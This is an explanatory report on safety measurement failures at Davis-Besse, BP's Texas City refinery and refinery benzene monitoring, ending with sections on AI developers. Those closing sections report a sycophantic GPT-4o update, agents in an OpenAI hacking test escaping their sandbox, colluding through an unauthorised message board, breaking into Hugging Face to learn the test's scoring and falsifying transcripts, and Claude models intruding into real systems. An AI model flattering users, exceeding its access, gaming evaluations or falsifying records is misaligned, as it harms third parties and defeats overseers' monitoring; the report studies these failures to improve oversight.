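Nobody knows how close the head came to failing. In 2004 the NRC preliminarily estimated that it would have lasted another 2 to 13 months from mid-February 2002. If the lower figure is right, FirstEnergy's original plan to run until 31 March would have left about two weeks to spare. The reactor had been running at 2,185 pounds per square inch, and a consultant to FirstEnergy had calculated that the lining could withstand more than 5,000. But when researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory tested a spare head with a similar cavity, it burst at 2,000 in one test and at 2,700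 in another.

### The number behind the delay

Several NRC officials had relied partly on a probabilistic risk assessment. In this method, engineers list the ways an accident could start and estimate how often each would happen. They multiply each frequency by the chance that the safety systems would then fail, and add up the results. For Davis-Besse the NRC considered one way of starting an accident, in which a crack grew around a nozzle until the nozzle shot out:

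- The NRC estimated that this would happen about once in 50 years of operation.
- If it did happen, the chance of damage to the reactor core was about 1 in 370.
- Multiplying the two gives a risk of core damage of about 1 in 18,500 per year.
- Over the seven weeks of delay, the risk comes to about 1 in 140,000, which the NRC rounded to 1 in 200,000.

Three engineering professors, John Lee, Thomas Pigford and Gary Was, reviewed this estimate for GAO and had trouble finding out where the first figure came from. FirstEnergy had calculated that a nozzle would come out about once in 390 years, assuming that earlier visual inspections would have missed only 5 per cent of leaks. The NRC's staff left those inspections out of its calculation and got once in 29 years, about 13 times as often. An NRC analyst then lowered this to once in 50 years, as a "best estimate". The reviewers got no clearer explanation,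 and the dozen or so people interviewed about the decision disagreed about who had supplied the figure.

Even this estimate was more than five times the limit in the NRC's own guidance, under which it generally refused any change to a plant that added more than 1 in 100,000 per year to the risk of core damage. The increase would have roughly doubled the risk already calculated for the plant. NRC (2004) replied that GAO's statement that the risk exceeded accepted levels was "not factually correct". The agency's staff argued that the added risk lasted only seven weeks and should be averaged over a year, which would make it borderline rather than unacceptable. The reviewers considered this inconsistent with the guidance. Long also objected that the risk had begun before 1 January. The same calculation would have failed the test if applied to the 150 days between the NRC's request and its deadline,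 so it could hardly justify a further 47 days.

The estimate's omissions were a more serious fault. FirstEnergy's analysts had excluded the four nozzles at the centre of the head because they thought these could not crack around their circumference. Three of the four had cracks through the wall, and one of those also had a crack around its circumference. The NRC ignored corrosion of the head and cracks along the length of the nozzles, which were probably the main source of the leak.

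A total of this kind is a sum,

R = f₁c₁ + f₂c₂ + f₃c₃ + …

where f is how often each kind of failure starts an accident and c is the chance that core damage follows. If the engineers leave out a kind of failure, the total is the same as if they had included it and set its frequency to zero. Had anyone at the NRC written "frequency of corrosion through the head: zero", a colleague would probably have objected. Because the line was missing, nobody had to defend it.

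Counting the corrosion risk as zero mattered because the other risk, that a nozzle would come out, was so small. The NRC's figures imply a chance of about 0.26 per cent over the seven weeks. If a hole in the head would have been just as likely to lead to core damage, a 0.26 per cent chance of corrosion breaking through in those weeks would have doubled the total risk, and a 5 per cent chance would have made it about 20 times as large. The NRC could not show that the chance of corrosion breaking through was below 0.26 per cent without looking at the head. A company that leaves isolation out when it adds up the expected harms of its chatbot is likewise assuming that this harm is zero.

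The reviewers also criticised the NRC for not calculating how uncertain its estimate was. Staff believed it was accurate to within a factor of two or three but gave no basis for this. The reviewers thought a proper calculation would have shown that the estimate was too uncertain to be of much use. That might have been reason enough to set the estimate aside, but the calculation would not have revealed that corrosion was missing, because it would only have varied the numbers already in the estimate.

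Analysts cannot list every way a reactor might fail, and they sometimes have good reasons to leave out a hazard, but corrosion of the head was a known one. Two plants had found serious corrosion on their vessel heads in 1987, and in 1998 an industry research institute published tests in which boric acid corroded hot steel. An NRC official later explained that the agency had not considered those tests because the institute had never formally submitted the report, a step for which the NRC charges a fee.

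GAO mainly criticised how the NRC had reached the decision. It did not call the decision wrong, given what the NRC knew and that no accident happened. Long objected more specifically that the NRC had used an unreliable model to make the inspection seem less urgent, when it needed inspections to build a reliable one.

### How much proof before a shutdown?

The NRC's standard for letting a plant run is "reasonable assurance" that the public will be safe. If the agency lacks that assurance, it can order a shutdown without proving that anything is broken. In December 2002 the agency's Inspector General, its internal watchdog, concluded that staff had informally set "an unreasonably high burden of requiring absolute proof of a safety problem". He also concluded that the wish to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown had largely driven the decision. GAO found nothing in the agency's records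 to confirm or refute this second conclusion.

GAO agreed about the standard of proof and called the result a Catch-22, since the NRC could get proof of a leak only by shutting the plant down. In effect, the burden of proof had moved from the plant's owner to the regulator. The deadline had made this shift easier. The NRC had chosen 31 December to give owners five months to arrange inspections, and had not calculated how far cracks might grow by then. When its staff had to explain why 31 December was any safer than 1 January, they had no good answer.

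NRC chairman Meserve (2003) replied on behalf of all the commissioners in January 2003, in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse*. He accepted part of one finding, agreeing that staff should have documented their reasons sooner and made sure they understood FirstEnergy's safety measures. He called the other four findings "unjustified, unfair, and misleading". Meserve wrote that the NRC had to know of an actual leak to order a shutdown for breaking the ban on leaks, but did not need absolute proof if it lacked reasonable assurance of safety. The staff had drafted their order on the second ground.

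The draft order supports Meserve's account of the rule, but the November meeting fits the Inspector General's account better, because the deciding question there was whether anyone thought the plant unsafe. The head of the NRC's reactor office had also told the Inspector General that it was legally difficult to write an order without knowing for certain that there were cracks. Meserve replied that no senior colleague remembered hearing such doubts.

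Meserve also argued that the inspection had proved the staff right about the nozzles, and that criticising them over corrosion they did not know about was "Monday-morning quarterbacking". The staff had correctly predicted the size and type of the cracks. But an inspection can reveal faults other than the one it is meant to check for, and the NRC had treated this one as if its value depended only on the chance of a nozzle coming out. Long thought that the leaks at six sister plants gave the agency enough grounds to order an inspection, and pointed out that it is circular to require staff to have information before they can demand it.

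### Protection against hazards nobody has measured

Davis-Besse had no accident, partly because nuclear engineers do not rely entirely on their lists of what can go wrong. They also build in safety margins by making parts much stronger than they need to be. A margin of this kind helps whatever the cause of the damage, and the thick steel of the head survived years of a kind of damage that nobody was monitoring. But the plant ran just as normally with a fifth of an inch of steel as it had with six inches, so normal operation did not show how much margin was left.

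Defence in depth means placing several barriers between a hazard and the public, so that no single failure can cause a disaster. At Davis-Besse the barriers were the metal tubes around the fuel, the reactor vessel, and a steel containment structure inside a thick concrete building. The plant also had emergency cooling, which is why the NRC put the chance of core damage after losing a nozzle at 1 in 370 rather than near certainty. That estimate depended heavily on an operator setting up and starting the right pumps.

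Operators at different plants can make the same mistake. In 1977 a valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, and an operator, misled by a rising water level, interfered with the emergency cooling. A supervisor noticed after twenty minutes, and the reactor was at only 9 per cent power, so there was no damage. The NRC and the manufacturer investigated but did not tell other plants what their operators should do. In March 1979 operators at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania made the same mistake at full power, and much of the core melted.

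When engineers do not know a value, they can also make a bounding assumption: they use the worst value they consider credible and check whether the plant would still be safe. The NRC's staff did this when they gave the earlier visual inspections no credit, although the analyst's "best estimate" then partly undid it. They could have done the same for corrosion. The head had last been accessible during refuelling in April 2000, about 20 months before the NRC's deadline. At the four inches a year seen in tests, acid could have removed about 6.7 inches of steel in that time, and the head was 6.63 inches thick. This calculation would have shown that the NRC could not rule out a hole, though not that there was one. A bounding assumption works only for a hazard that someone has thought of and can put a limit on.

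Mandatory inspection depends least on anyone's estimate, provided that inspectors can see what matters. American rules required plants to inspect the reactor head but not to remove the insulation above it, so a plant could comply without seeing every nozzle. The 2002 inspection was far more thorough, but its main discovery was accidental. The crew was looking for cracks and found the hole because a nozzle moved while they were working on the metal itself. A risk calculation could not have revealed this unexpected failure, because it includes only the failures that somebody has put into it.

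From February 2003 the NRC required plants to examine their vessel heads much more thoroughly. It trained inspectors to recognise the signs of acid corrosion, and its new inspection requirements added at least 200 hours of work per reactor each year. FirstEnergy replaced the vessel head and the plant's management. It restarted the reactor in March 2004, after spending about $640 million on repairs, operations and replacement electricity.

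The NRC made less progress on the general problem of hazards missing from its calculations. By March 2004 it had carried out fewer than half of its task force's recommendations, according to GAO. It had indefinitely postponed a study of how to estimate the risk from the slow decay of parts such as reactor vessels, because it lacked the resources. It also rejected GAO's advice to write specific guidance on when to shut a plant down, because it thought its existing rules were sufficient and that senior managers should decide unusual cases. And it turned down its task force's recommendation to let staff review important industry safety reports that nobody had formally submitted. The agency had said it didn't consider the corrosion tests because they had not been formally submitted.

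## What did the process industry learn from watching the wrong measurements?

BP constantly measured safety at its large oil refinery in Texas City, Texas, whereas nobody at Davis-Besse was measuring the condition of the steel. In July 2004 the Texas City managers reported their "best ever" injury rate. Eight months later an explosion at the refinery killed 15 people and injured 180.

The injury rate mostly reflected personal safety, which concerns accidents such as falls, electric shocks and vehicle collisions. Process safety concerns fires, explosions and toxic releases. Hopkins (2009), in *Thinking about process safety*, points out that most injuries and deaths come from personal hazards, so injury statistics mainly reflect how well a company manages those hazards. An explosion can kill many people, but explosions are so rare that the risk of one hardly affects the figures for an ordinary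 year.

### What the instruments showed

The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) investigated the accident for two years. According to its report, *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), the accident began on the morning of 23 March 2005, when staff were restarting part of the refinery after a month of maintenance. They were pumping flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower that separated it into lighter and heavier parts. After a misunderstanding about which storage tanks were full, an operator closed the valve that let liquid out of the bottom of the tower. The pumps then kept filling the tower for about three hours.

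The instrument that measured the level covered only a five-foot span near the bottom of the tower. The CSB later calculated how high the liquid really was:

| Time | Level on the operator's screen | Actual level |
|---|---|---|
| 11:16 am | 8.65 feet | 67 feet |
| 11:50 am | 8.4 feet | 98 feet |
| 12:42 pm | 8 feet | 140 feet |
| 1:04 pm | 7.9 feet | 158 feet |

The level reading fell while the tower filled. Once liquid completely covered the instrument, the reading depended on the liquid's density rather than its depth, and the liquid was becoming less dense as a furnace heated it. Technicians had also not calibrated the instrument for this liquid at working temperatures. The falling reading did not alarm the operator, because the level normally dropped as the tower warmed up.

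Several other instruments could have exposed the error. One high-level alarm went off at 3:09 am and stayed on until the explosion, but crews routinely filled the tower past that point. A backup alarm never sounded because worn parts had jammed it. The glass gauge on the side of the tower had been too dirty to read for years. A flow meter showed about 4,100 barrels a day leaving when almost nothing was.

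Even with that false reading, simple arithmetic would have revealed the problem. About 20,000 barrels a day were entering the unit, and the difference between inflow and outflow would have raised the level by roughly 30 feet an hour. But the operator's screen for outflow did not show inflow.

Just before 1:14 pm the liquid spilled over the top of the tower, and the pressure opened the tower's relief valves. About 52,000 gallons flowed through them into a drum whose chimney was open to the air. The drum's own high-level alarm also failed, because its float was damaged. Technicians had often tested this alarm by pushing the float up with a rod. The test showed that the switch worked, but a float with a hole in it would still pass.

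Liquid shot out of the chimney and evaporated into a cloud, which an idling pickup truck probably ignited. The explosion killed 15 people, all contractors who weren't needed for the restart. They were working in or near temporary office trailers, some of which BP had placed within about 120 feet of the drum.

Supervisors had known that the level instrument needed repair but had put it off until after the restart. The refinery's computer records also showed that the level had gone above the instrument's range in more than three quarters of the startups over the previous five years, and had stayed there for over an hour in nearly half of them. Operators did not report this, and managers did not look at the data.

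### How a good injury rate misled BP

Other figures got worse while the injury rate improved. Leaks and other releases at the refinery rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. Fuller reporting might explain part of the rise, but in 2004 the refinery also ranked last of 29 Gulf Coast refineries for the share of time its equipment was fit to run. BP tracked the number of releases but did not use that count to manage the refinery.

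The injury rate was not even a good guide to deaths. BP counted a death the same as any other recordable injury, so the three deaths at the refinery in 2004 had little effect on the rate.

Many people at the refinery knew that something was wrong. Consultants who surveyed 1,080 employees in late 2004 reported "an exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents". Workers told them that managers were "too worried about seat belts". In a business plan dated eight days before the explosion, the refinery's managers warned that someone would probably be killed there within 12 to 18 months. BP's senior executives had considered stepping in but did not, because injury rates had improved.

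BP also had the right advice from its own staff. After three accidents at its Grangemouth refinery in Scotland in 2000, three of its senior engineers wrote an article, published in 2004, explaining that measures such as days off work are a poor guide to process safety. One of the three engineers was the process safety manager at Texas City.

OSHA, the federal workplace safety regulator, had a similar problem because it concentrated its inspections on sites with high injury rates. After the explosion, its inspectors found 301 violations of the most serious kind at Texas City.

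At the CSB's urging, BP set up an independent panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state, to examine all five of its American refineries. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) found serious process safety problems at every one. It concluded that BP had "mistakenly interpreted" improving injury rates as a sign of acceptable process safety, as Izundu reported in the *Oil & Gas Journal*.

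Suppose that 70 per cent of refineries with sound process safety have a good injury rate, and so do 65 per cent of refineries without it. A good injury rate then has a likelihood ratio of 0.65/0.70, or 0.93, and lowers a 10 per cent prior probability of unsound process safety only to 9.4 per cent. If injuries and unsound process safety shared most of their causes, perhaps only 20 per cent of the unsound refineries would have a good injury rate, and a good rate would lower the probability to 3.1 per cent. So a good score on one harm is little evidence about another unless the company knows that the two share causes.

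Even when a score and a hazard share causes, the score can also mislead if the company improves it without addressing those causes. Tired and poorly trained staff are probably more likely both to fall off ladders and to overfill towers, and the Texas City operators had worked 12-hour shifts for at least 29 days in a row. But BP's campaigns focused on getting workers to follow safety rules, which may well prevent falls but would not fix a jammed alarm. A chatbot company would repeat BP's error if it took high user-satisfaction scores as a sign that its product isolates nobody.

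### Studying hazards and changes in advance

Since 1992 OSHA has required plants that handle large amounts of dangerous chemicals to analyse their hazards and to review changes before making them. The Texas City refinery did both badly. British law requires more of offshore oil platforms, whose operators must submit a safety case.

The refinery used hazard and operability studies, or HAZOPs, for its main hazard analyses. In a HAZOP, a team with varied expertise goes through a plant section by section, combining quantities such as flow, level and pressure with guide words such as "no", "more" and "reverse". For "more level" in a tower, the team asks what could cause it, what would happen next, and whether the existing safeguards would be enough. If they would not, the team recommends a change.

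Teams at Texas City studied this unit in 1993, 1998 and 2003. None identified that an overfilled tower could send liquid through the relief valves and out of the drum. The 1998 team did not consider two 1994 incidents at the drum, and the 2003 team did not consider another from 1999.

A separate review of the relief valves dismissed overfilling as not credible, because the tower had a level instrument and an alarm. But because the refinery had not recognised overfilling as a hazard, it left both devices off its list of critical equipment and maintained them poorly.

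A HAZOP can still find things that no test would. A team applying the guide word "more" to a chatbot's "hours of daily use" would raise the question of isolation within minutes. But the method is built to find departures from intended operation, and a chatbot might isolate people while working exactly as its designers intended.

Management of change means reviewing the safety of every alteration to a plant before making it. At Texas City this should have kept the trailers away from the drum. The team that reviewed the largest trailer correctly noted that it would stand within 350 feet of hazardous equipment and so needed a special analysis. Nobody on the team knew how to do the analysis, so they attached a drawing of the trailer's interior instead. Contractors moved in before the review was finished. BP then put nine more trailers nearby without any review.

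OSHA's rule covers changes to chemicals, technology, equipment, procedures and facilities, but not to budgets or staffing. BP did not formally review the safety effects of its budget cuts or of a reorganisation of the refinery's management. It also cut the central training department from 28 people to eight. In a 2002 survey that the CSB cites, only 44 per cent of chemical companies included organisational changes in their reviews.

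### Leading and lagging indicators

The CSB wanted companies to measure process safety directly, with two kinds of indicator. Lagging indicators count things that have already gone wrong, such as leaks and near misses. Leading indicators track whether safeguards are in working order, for example the share of inspections that staff finish on time.

In 2007 the CSB asked the American Petroleum Institute (API), the oil industry's trade association, and the United Steelworkers union to write a standard together. API published it in 2010 as Recommended Practice 754 and issued a fourth edition in August 2026. The tier names below come from API's *Process Safety Performance Indicators for the Refining and Petrochemical Industries* (2016) and from slides by Keim of API. The examples show roughly how the tiers would apply to Texas City.

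| Tier | What it counts | Example from Texas City | Meant for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Releases with greater consequences | The explosion | The public |
| 2 | Releases with lesser consequences | A small leak of flammable liquid | The public |
| 3 | Challenges to safety systems | A startup in which the level went out of range | The company |
| 4 | Operating discipline and management | Overdue repairs to alarms | The company |

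Events in the lower tiers are far more common, so a company can learn from them sooner. Suppose a badly run refinery has a Tier 1 event every two years on average, and a well-run one every four. The badly run refinery will still have no Tier 1 event in 61 per cent of years, compared with 78 per cent for the well-run one, so a year without an event is weak evidence that a refinery is well run. By contrast, managers at Texas City would almost certainly have found the tower above its range if they had looked at a handful of startups.

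According to API (2026), Tiers 3 and 4 are for internal use because they are unique to each plant. They would indeed be hard to compare across plants, but keeping them internal means that people living near a refinery can expect to see only the counts that take longest to reveal a problem.

Those people also had little say in the standard. Three unions, including the Steelworkers, withdrew from the drafting committee in August 2009, according to Keim's slides. The CSB's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2022) notes that the committee behind the 2021 edition had no community leaders, regulators or environmental groups, although API had invited wide participation. Fifteen years after asking for the standard, the CSB nevertheless accepted it as an adequate response.

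### Do the indicators predict accidents?

*Major Accident Indicators in High-Risk Industries*, a literature review initiated by Norway's petroleum safety regulator, found neither proof nor agreement about which indicators are valid, effective and reliable. *Process safety indicators, a review of literature* reached a similar conclusion. It also reports that the original research casts doubt on both the distinction between leading and lagging indicators and attempts to quantify them.

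Even if the indicators worked, this would be hard to prove because major accidents are rare. Suppose an indicator divides refineries into two equal groups, and refineries in the worse group are twice as likely to have a major accident. If the industry has ten such accidents in a decade, researchers would have only about a one-in-ten chance of finding a statistically significant difference. The lack of proof is therefore poor evidence that the indicators are useless.

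Companies can improve many leading indicators on paper without making a plant safer. At BP's Texas City refinery, maintenance staff could close a job on the computer without doing the work, and before the restart a supervisor initialled instrument checks that nobody had completed. A count of finished jobs would have included both. In 2003 BP stopped using the completion of process safety tasks to calculate bonuses, and the completion rate fell from 95 per cent in 2002 to 79 per cent in 2004. Restoring the bonus might have led staff to do more of the tasks, or only to record more of them as done.

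Accidents have continued since the standard came out. The CSB's *Investigation Digest* (2025), which marks twenty years since Texas City, discusses a later fatal release and fire at the Toledo refinery in Ohio, one of the five refineries that the Baker panel had examined. One accident isn't enough to tell whether the indicators help. The best argument for them is that a broken alarm needs repair whether or not counts of broken alarms predict explosions.

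### Measuring benzene at the fence

Recommended Practice 754 also leaves out some harms on purpose. According to slides from API, it excludes slips, falls and routine emissions. Those emissions include benzene, which causes cancer and escapes from refineries every day.

About 85 per cent of a refinery's benzene emissions come from sources such as tanks, leaking equipment and waste water, so they never pass through a chimney where someone could measure them. Refineries had reported emissions for years before the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued a rule in 2015 that required them to measure benzene around their boundaries. Most began measuring in January 2018.

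The EPA Office of Inspector General's *The EPA Should Enhance Oversight to Ensure that All Refineries Comply* (2023) describes how refineries measure benzene. Monitors around the fence collect it for two weeks at a time. For each period, the refinery subtracts the lowest reading from the highest to exclude benzene that drifted in from elsewhere. It then averages the differences over 26 periods. If the average is above 9 micrograms per cubic metre, the refinery must find and correct the cause.

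The EPA based the figure of 9 on the emissions that refineries had reported, not on health. It modelled the benzene levels these emissions would produce at the fence and concluded that no refinery obeying the pollution rules should exceed 9. The monitors therefore tested the earlier estimates. Between January 2018 and September 2021, 25 of 118 refineries exceeded the limit at least once. In one two-week period, a refinery in Artesia, New Mexico, recorded 998.

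Some of those 25 may have reported their normal emissions accurately and then had a fault or broken a rule, but the calculations had not revealed that either. The results also do not fully confirm what the other 93 reported, because a refinery whose reported emissions implied a level of 1 could have emitted several times as much and stayed below 9.

Some refineries then reduced their measured benzene figures by amounts they had modelled rather than measured. The rule let refineries subtract benzene from nearby sources that it did not cover, if they used extra monitors to determine the amount. The EPA had approved 13 such plans. The Inspector General's staff examined five, all from the company Valero, and found that every one relied on modelling alone. For one period at Valero's Corpus Christi East refinery, the measured difference was 385 and the reported figure was 3. Other sources may have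 produced the missing 382, but nobody could check without the extra monitors. Five refineries also failed to submit any data for at least one period, and one of them missed 13 periods.

High readings did not always lead to action. Thirteen of the 25 refineries had ten or more further two-week readings above 9, and three of these never got their average back down during the period. Exceeding the limit was not itself a violation, and the rule set no deadline for getting back below it, so state officials were unsure when they could act. The states took no enforcement action at the nine refineries with the worst records, and the EPA took enforcement action at only one of them.

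The second-worst record belonged to a refinery in Philadelphia, which exploded in June 2019 and then closed. EPA inspectors visited three times that summer, but they were looking for hydrogen fluoride, a more urgent danger. Benzene stayed above 9 in most periods for the next two years. Badly maintained equipment might cause both benzene leaks and explosions, but one refinery is not enough to show it.

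Average benzene levels fell after monitoring began. The Environmental Integrity Project counted six refineries above the limit in 2023, down from 12 in 2020, as reported in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Cancer-Causing Benzene Cut In Half At US Refineries In 2023*. Monitoring probably helped because it showed refineries where to look for leaks, but closures such as Philadelphia's also removed some of the worst sources. The EPA agreed to all six of the audit's recommendations, including one to add real monitoring to plans that relied on models. Its Office of Inspector General still lists one of the six as open.

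## What have AI developers found once they started to measure?

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. By 27 April, the company could see that something was wrong. The new version flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. AI researchers call this excessive agreement with the user sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) cites a case in which ChatGPT congratulated a user on speaking out after the user reported that they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls.

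OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks made before the update's release. The update generally did well on automatic tests of ability and behaviour. Users also seemed to like it in an A/B test, where a small group tries the new version while others keep the old one. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered deliberate misuse. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although its published rules for its models discouraged it. Some staff were researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release checks.

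Experienced staff also talked to each new model before release, in what they called "vibe checks", and some thought that this one "felt" slightly off. Nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had to choose between their unease and the good results, and it released the update because the users who tried it had liked it.

The users' approval was worse than weak evidence against sycophancy. If people like a model that agrees with them, a sycophantic model is more likely than an honest one to do well in a test of what people like. Suppose that 80 per cent of sycophantic updates would pass such a test, and 60 per cent of others. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of 1.33, and should raise a 10 per cent prior probability of sycophancy to about 13 per cent. BP's injury rate at Texas City was nearly useless as evidence about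 explosions, whereas a pass here would be slight evidence of the harm. Users' ratings also affected the model's training. In the stage called reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, software scores them, and the model learns to produce more of the kinds that score well. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the scores. It later judged that this and other changes had together weakened the main score, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

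The testers' unease was vague but probably stronger evidence. If they would have felt uneasy about 60 per cent of sycophantic updates and 20 per cent of others, their unease should have raised the same prior to 25 per cent. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. A 25 per cent chance of a fault reaching all of them would have justified delaying the update for a few days to write a proper test.

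OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday and began restoring the previous version on Monday 28 April, which took about a day. It promised to add sycophancy tests to its release checks and to let problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality block a release, even if the only evidence was testers' judgement. It also planned to try some updates on volunteers first, and said it would announce even small updates, with their known limitations. It had not announced this update because it expected the effects to be subtle.

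Three months later, Georgetown Law pointed out that OpenAI had published only general summaries of its fixes and had not arranged independent verification. It also relayed AI experts' warning that models may learn to flatter more skilfully. The April update lasted only a few days because its flattery was blatant. Users would have had much less reason to complain about a slightly too agreeable model, and OpenAI's checks at the time were no more likely to catch it.

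### Counting users in distress

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated how many ChatGPT users showed signs of three kinds of trouble in a given week. The percentages below come from its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). City AM's *ChatGPT* put 0.07 per cent at about 560,000 people. That implies 800 million weekly users, the total used in the last column.

| Signs in conversations | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week |
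|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

To make the estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to how each kind of trouble appears in a conversation, asked clinicians to review the guides, and looked for the signs in real use. Some people are counted in more than one row. The rows also differ in what they count, since the suicide figure for users covers only explicit signs and the one for messages includes implicit signs too.

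These figures count people who showed signs of distress, whether or not ChatGPT harmed them. Many would have been in distress anyway, and some may have turned to ChatGPT because of it.

OpenAI warned that its estimates might change materially, because small differences in method matter a lot when the signs are so rare. Suppose 0.07 per cent of users show signs of psychosis or mania, and a detector catches 80 per cent of them but wrongly flags one in every thousand other users. It would flag about 0.16 per cent of all users, more than twice the true share, and nearly two thirds of those would be false alarms. A detector that caught only half the real cases and raised no false alarms would give 0.035 per cent, half the true share. OpenAI acknowledged this trade-off but published neither its detection rate nor its false-alarm rate, so outsiders cannot tell whether the estimates are too high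 or too low. It has also said its filters sometimes failed to block content because they underestimated how severe it was.

The last row comes closest to the isolation that the chatbot manager had no way to measure, but it measures isolation only weakly. OpenAI's guide to emotional reliance covers people who seem attached to the model at the expense of their relationships with other people. But a detector that reads conversations will miss a user who has stopped seeing friends and never mentions it, and a weekly count cannot show whether particular people are becoming more isolated over several months.

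The same project produced new release tests, which OpenAI ran on the version of GPT-5 it had released in August. *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a supplement to the safety report published with the model, reports that this version avoided forbidden responses in 27 per cent of the mental-health cases and 51 per cent of the emotional-reliance cases. The model scored lowest in these two of the 13 categories, the only two for which OpenAI had no test when it released the model.

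The scores were low partly because OpenAI looked for cases that its existing models handled badly. It had also built the tests in the other categories to be difficult, but had presumably had time to improve its models on those. After an update in October, the two scores rose to 93 and 98 per cent.

Some of that improvement may be specific to the tests, because OpenAI used the same guides to train the model and to score it. OpenAI estimated that in real use the October version gave 65 to 80 per cent fewer unsatisfactory responses than the August one. Clinicians who compared the October version with the older GPT-4o on difficult conversations found 39 to 52 per cent fewer. Both figures could be right, because they compare different models on different conversations. The clinicians agreed with one another on whether a response was acceptable only 71 to 77 per cent of the time, which limits how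 precise any such score can be.

OpenAI has committed to testing every future model for emotional reliance and for mental-health emergencies other than suicide. It has also worked on recognising dangers that become clear only over time, but so far only for self-harm and harm to others.

### A break-in after several warnings

By 2026 developers were regularly testing how well AI agents could break into computer systems. An agent is a model that uses software tools to work on a task by itself, sometimes for many hours. Developers run these tests in a sandbox, an environment the agent should not be able to leave, and switch off the usual safeguards to see what the model can do.

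In July 2026 agents in an OpenAI test got out onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were apparently trying to do better on the test. OpenAI later published a technical report on the incident, which includes these earlier signs:

| Date | What came to OpenAI's attention | How staff responded |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July incidents did not know how significant this was |
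| 27 June | A security tool flagged suspicious activity, which staff traced to agents in a hacking test | On-call staff decided that the test could continue |
| 5 July | Agents had taken control of an internal service, which had then failed | Staff repaired the service, and hacking tests resumed on 7 July |
| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced a break-in the day before | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the break-in had affected its own data |
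| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual activity on internal accounts | Staff investigated, and linked it to Hugging Face the next day |

The agents had broken into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced the attack four days before OpenAI knew that its agents were involved. OpenAI's monitoring had raised alarms on 27 June and 5 July, and people investigated both times. On 27 June they traced the activity to agents using an improvised message board, but the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents did not realise that the board existed or why it mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI accepted that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

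OpenAI invited two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to study what the agents had done. The three spent six days at the company. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents, each supposed to work alone, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack, which seemed to be aimed more at learning how the test was scored than at stealing the answers.

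Even with such good access, the investigators could not examine everything. They had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and relied heavily on AI tools, which they called "often-unreliable", to read them. Agents had falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts. OpenAI supplied a fuller set of records only after the investigators pointed out gaps in the first set. OpenAI also set the scope, which excluded the earlier incidents in training and the company's own investigation.

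OpenAI improved its monitor using what it had learned from the break-in, then carried out a look-back on the training, searching existing records for something that nobody had been watching for when they were made. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that during one of the training runs behind the main model involved, agents increasingly communicated without permission and probed systems that they should have left alone. In some cases the training had rewarded them for using methods that OpenAI did not intend. OpenAI had started this training in May and June, so at least some of the evidence was probably available before the attack.

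The look-back also covered the test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some of those may be impossible. Of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board, 93 per cent were among those 198. A developer could have counted the unsolved tasks before the break-in, but the number would have seemed like a measure of the test's difficulty rather than a safety warning.

In August OpenAI promised to use much more computing power to monitor the reasoning its models write out as they work, so that it could intervene sooner when they misbehave. It could have had some of this protection earlier. According to its technical report, safeguards already running on its public products would have classified the Hugging Face attack as unsafe.

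### What Anthropic found in its old tests

OpenAI announced its agents' part in the break-in on 21 July. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its own hacking tests for cases in which its Claude models had reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the search, which covered 141,006 test runs. By the day after the search began, staff had found three incidents in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems. The evaluation company Irregular had set up the tests. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left a connection open. In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 real systems installed.

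The two organisations that Anthropic was initially able to reach had not noticed the intrusions, so reports from victims would not have revealed these cases. Hugging Face, however, had discovered its own intrusion.

Only six of the 141,006 runs were involved, or about one in 23,500. Anthropic acknowledges in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that until then it had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts from its evaluations. A random sample of 1 per cent of these runs would have had about a 6 per cent chance of including any of the six, and a sample of 10 per cent would have had a 47 per cent chance.

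In August, while collecting transcripts for METR to examine, Anthropic staff found a set of tests with internet access that the July search had missed. Those tests included a fourth incident, from January 2026, three months before the earliest one Anthropic had known about. Anthropic disclosed it in September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. The four incidents do not include a separate case that the UK's AI Security Institute reported from its own tests of Mythos 5.

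Anthropic had also changed its mind about the first three. In July it had attributed them mainly to the faulty setup, because the models had reasoned that they were in a simulation. Researchers then restarted the models from various points in the transcripts and altered the evidence to see whether their behaviour changed. They concluded that the models had tended to explain away signs that the systems were real, and had been reckless in pursuing their task. Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims based on the models' own accounts of their beliefs.

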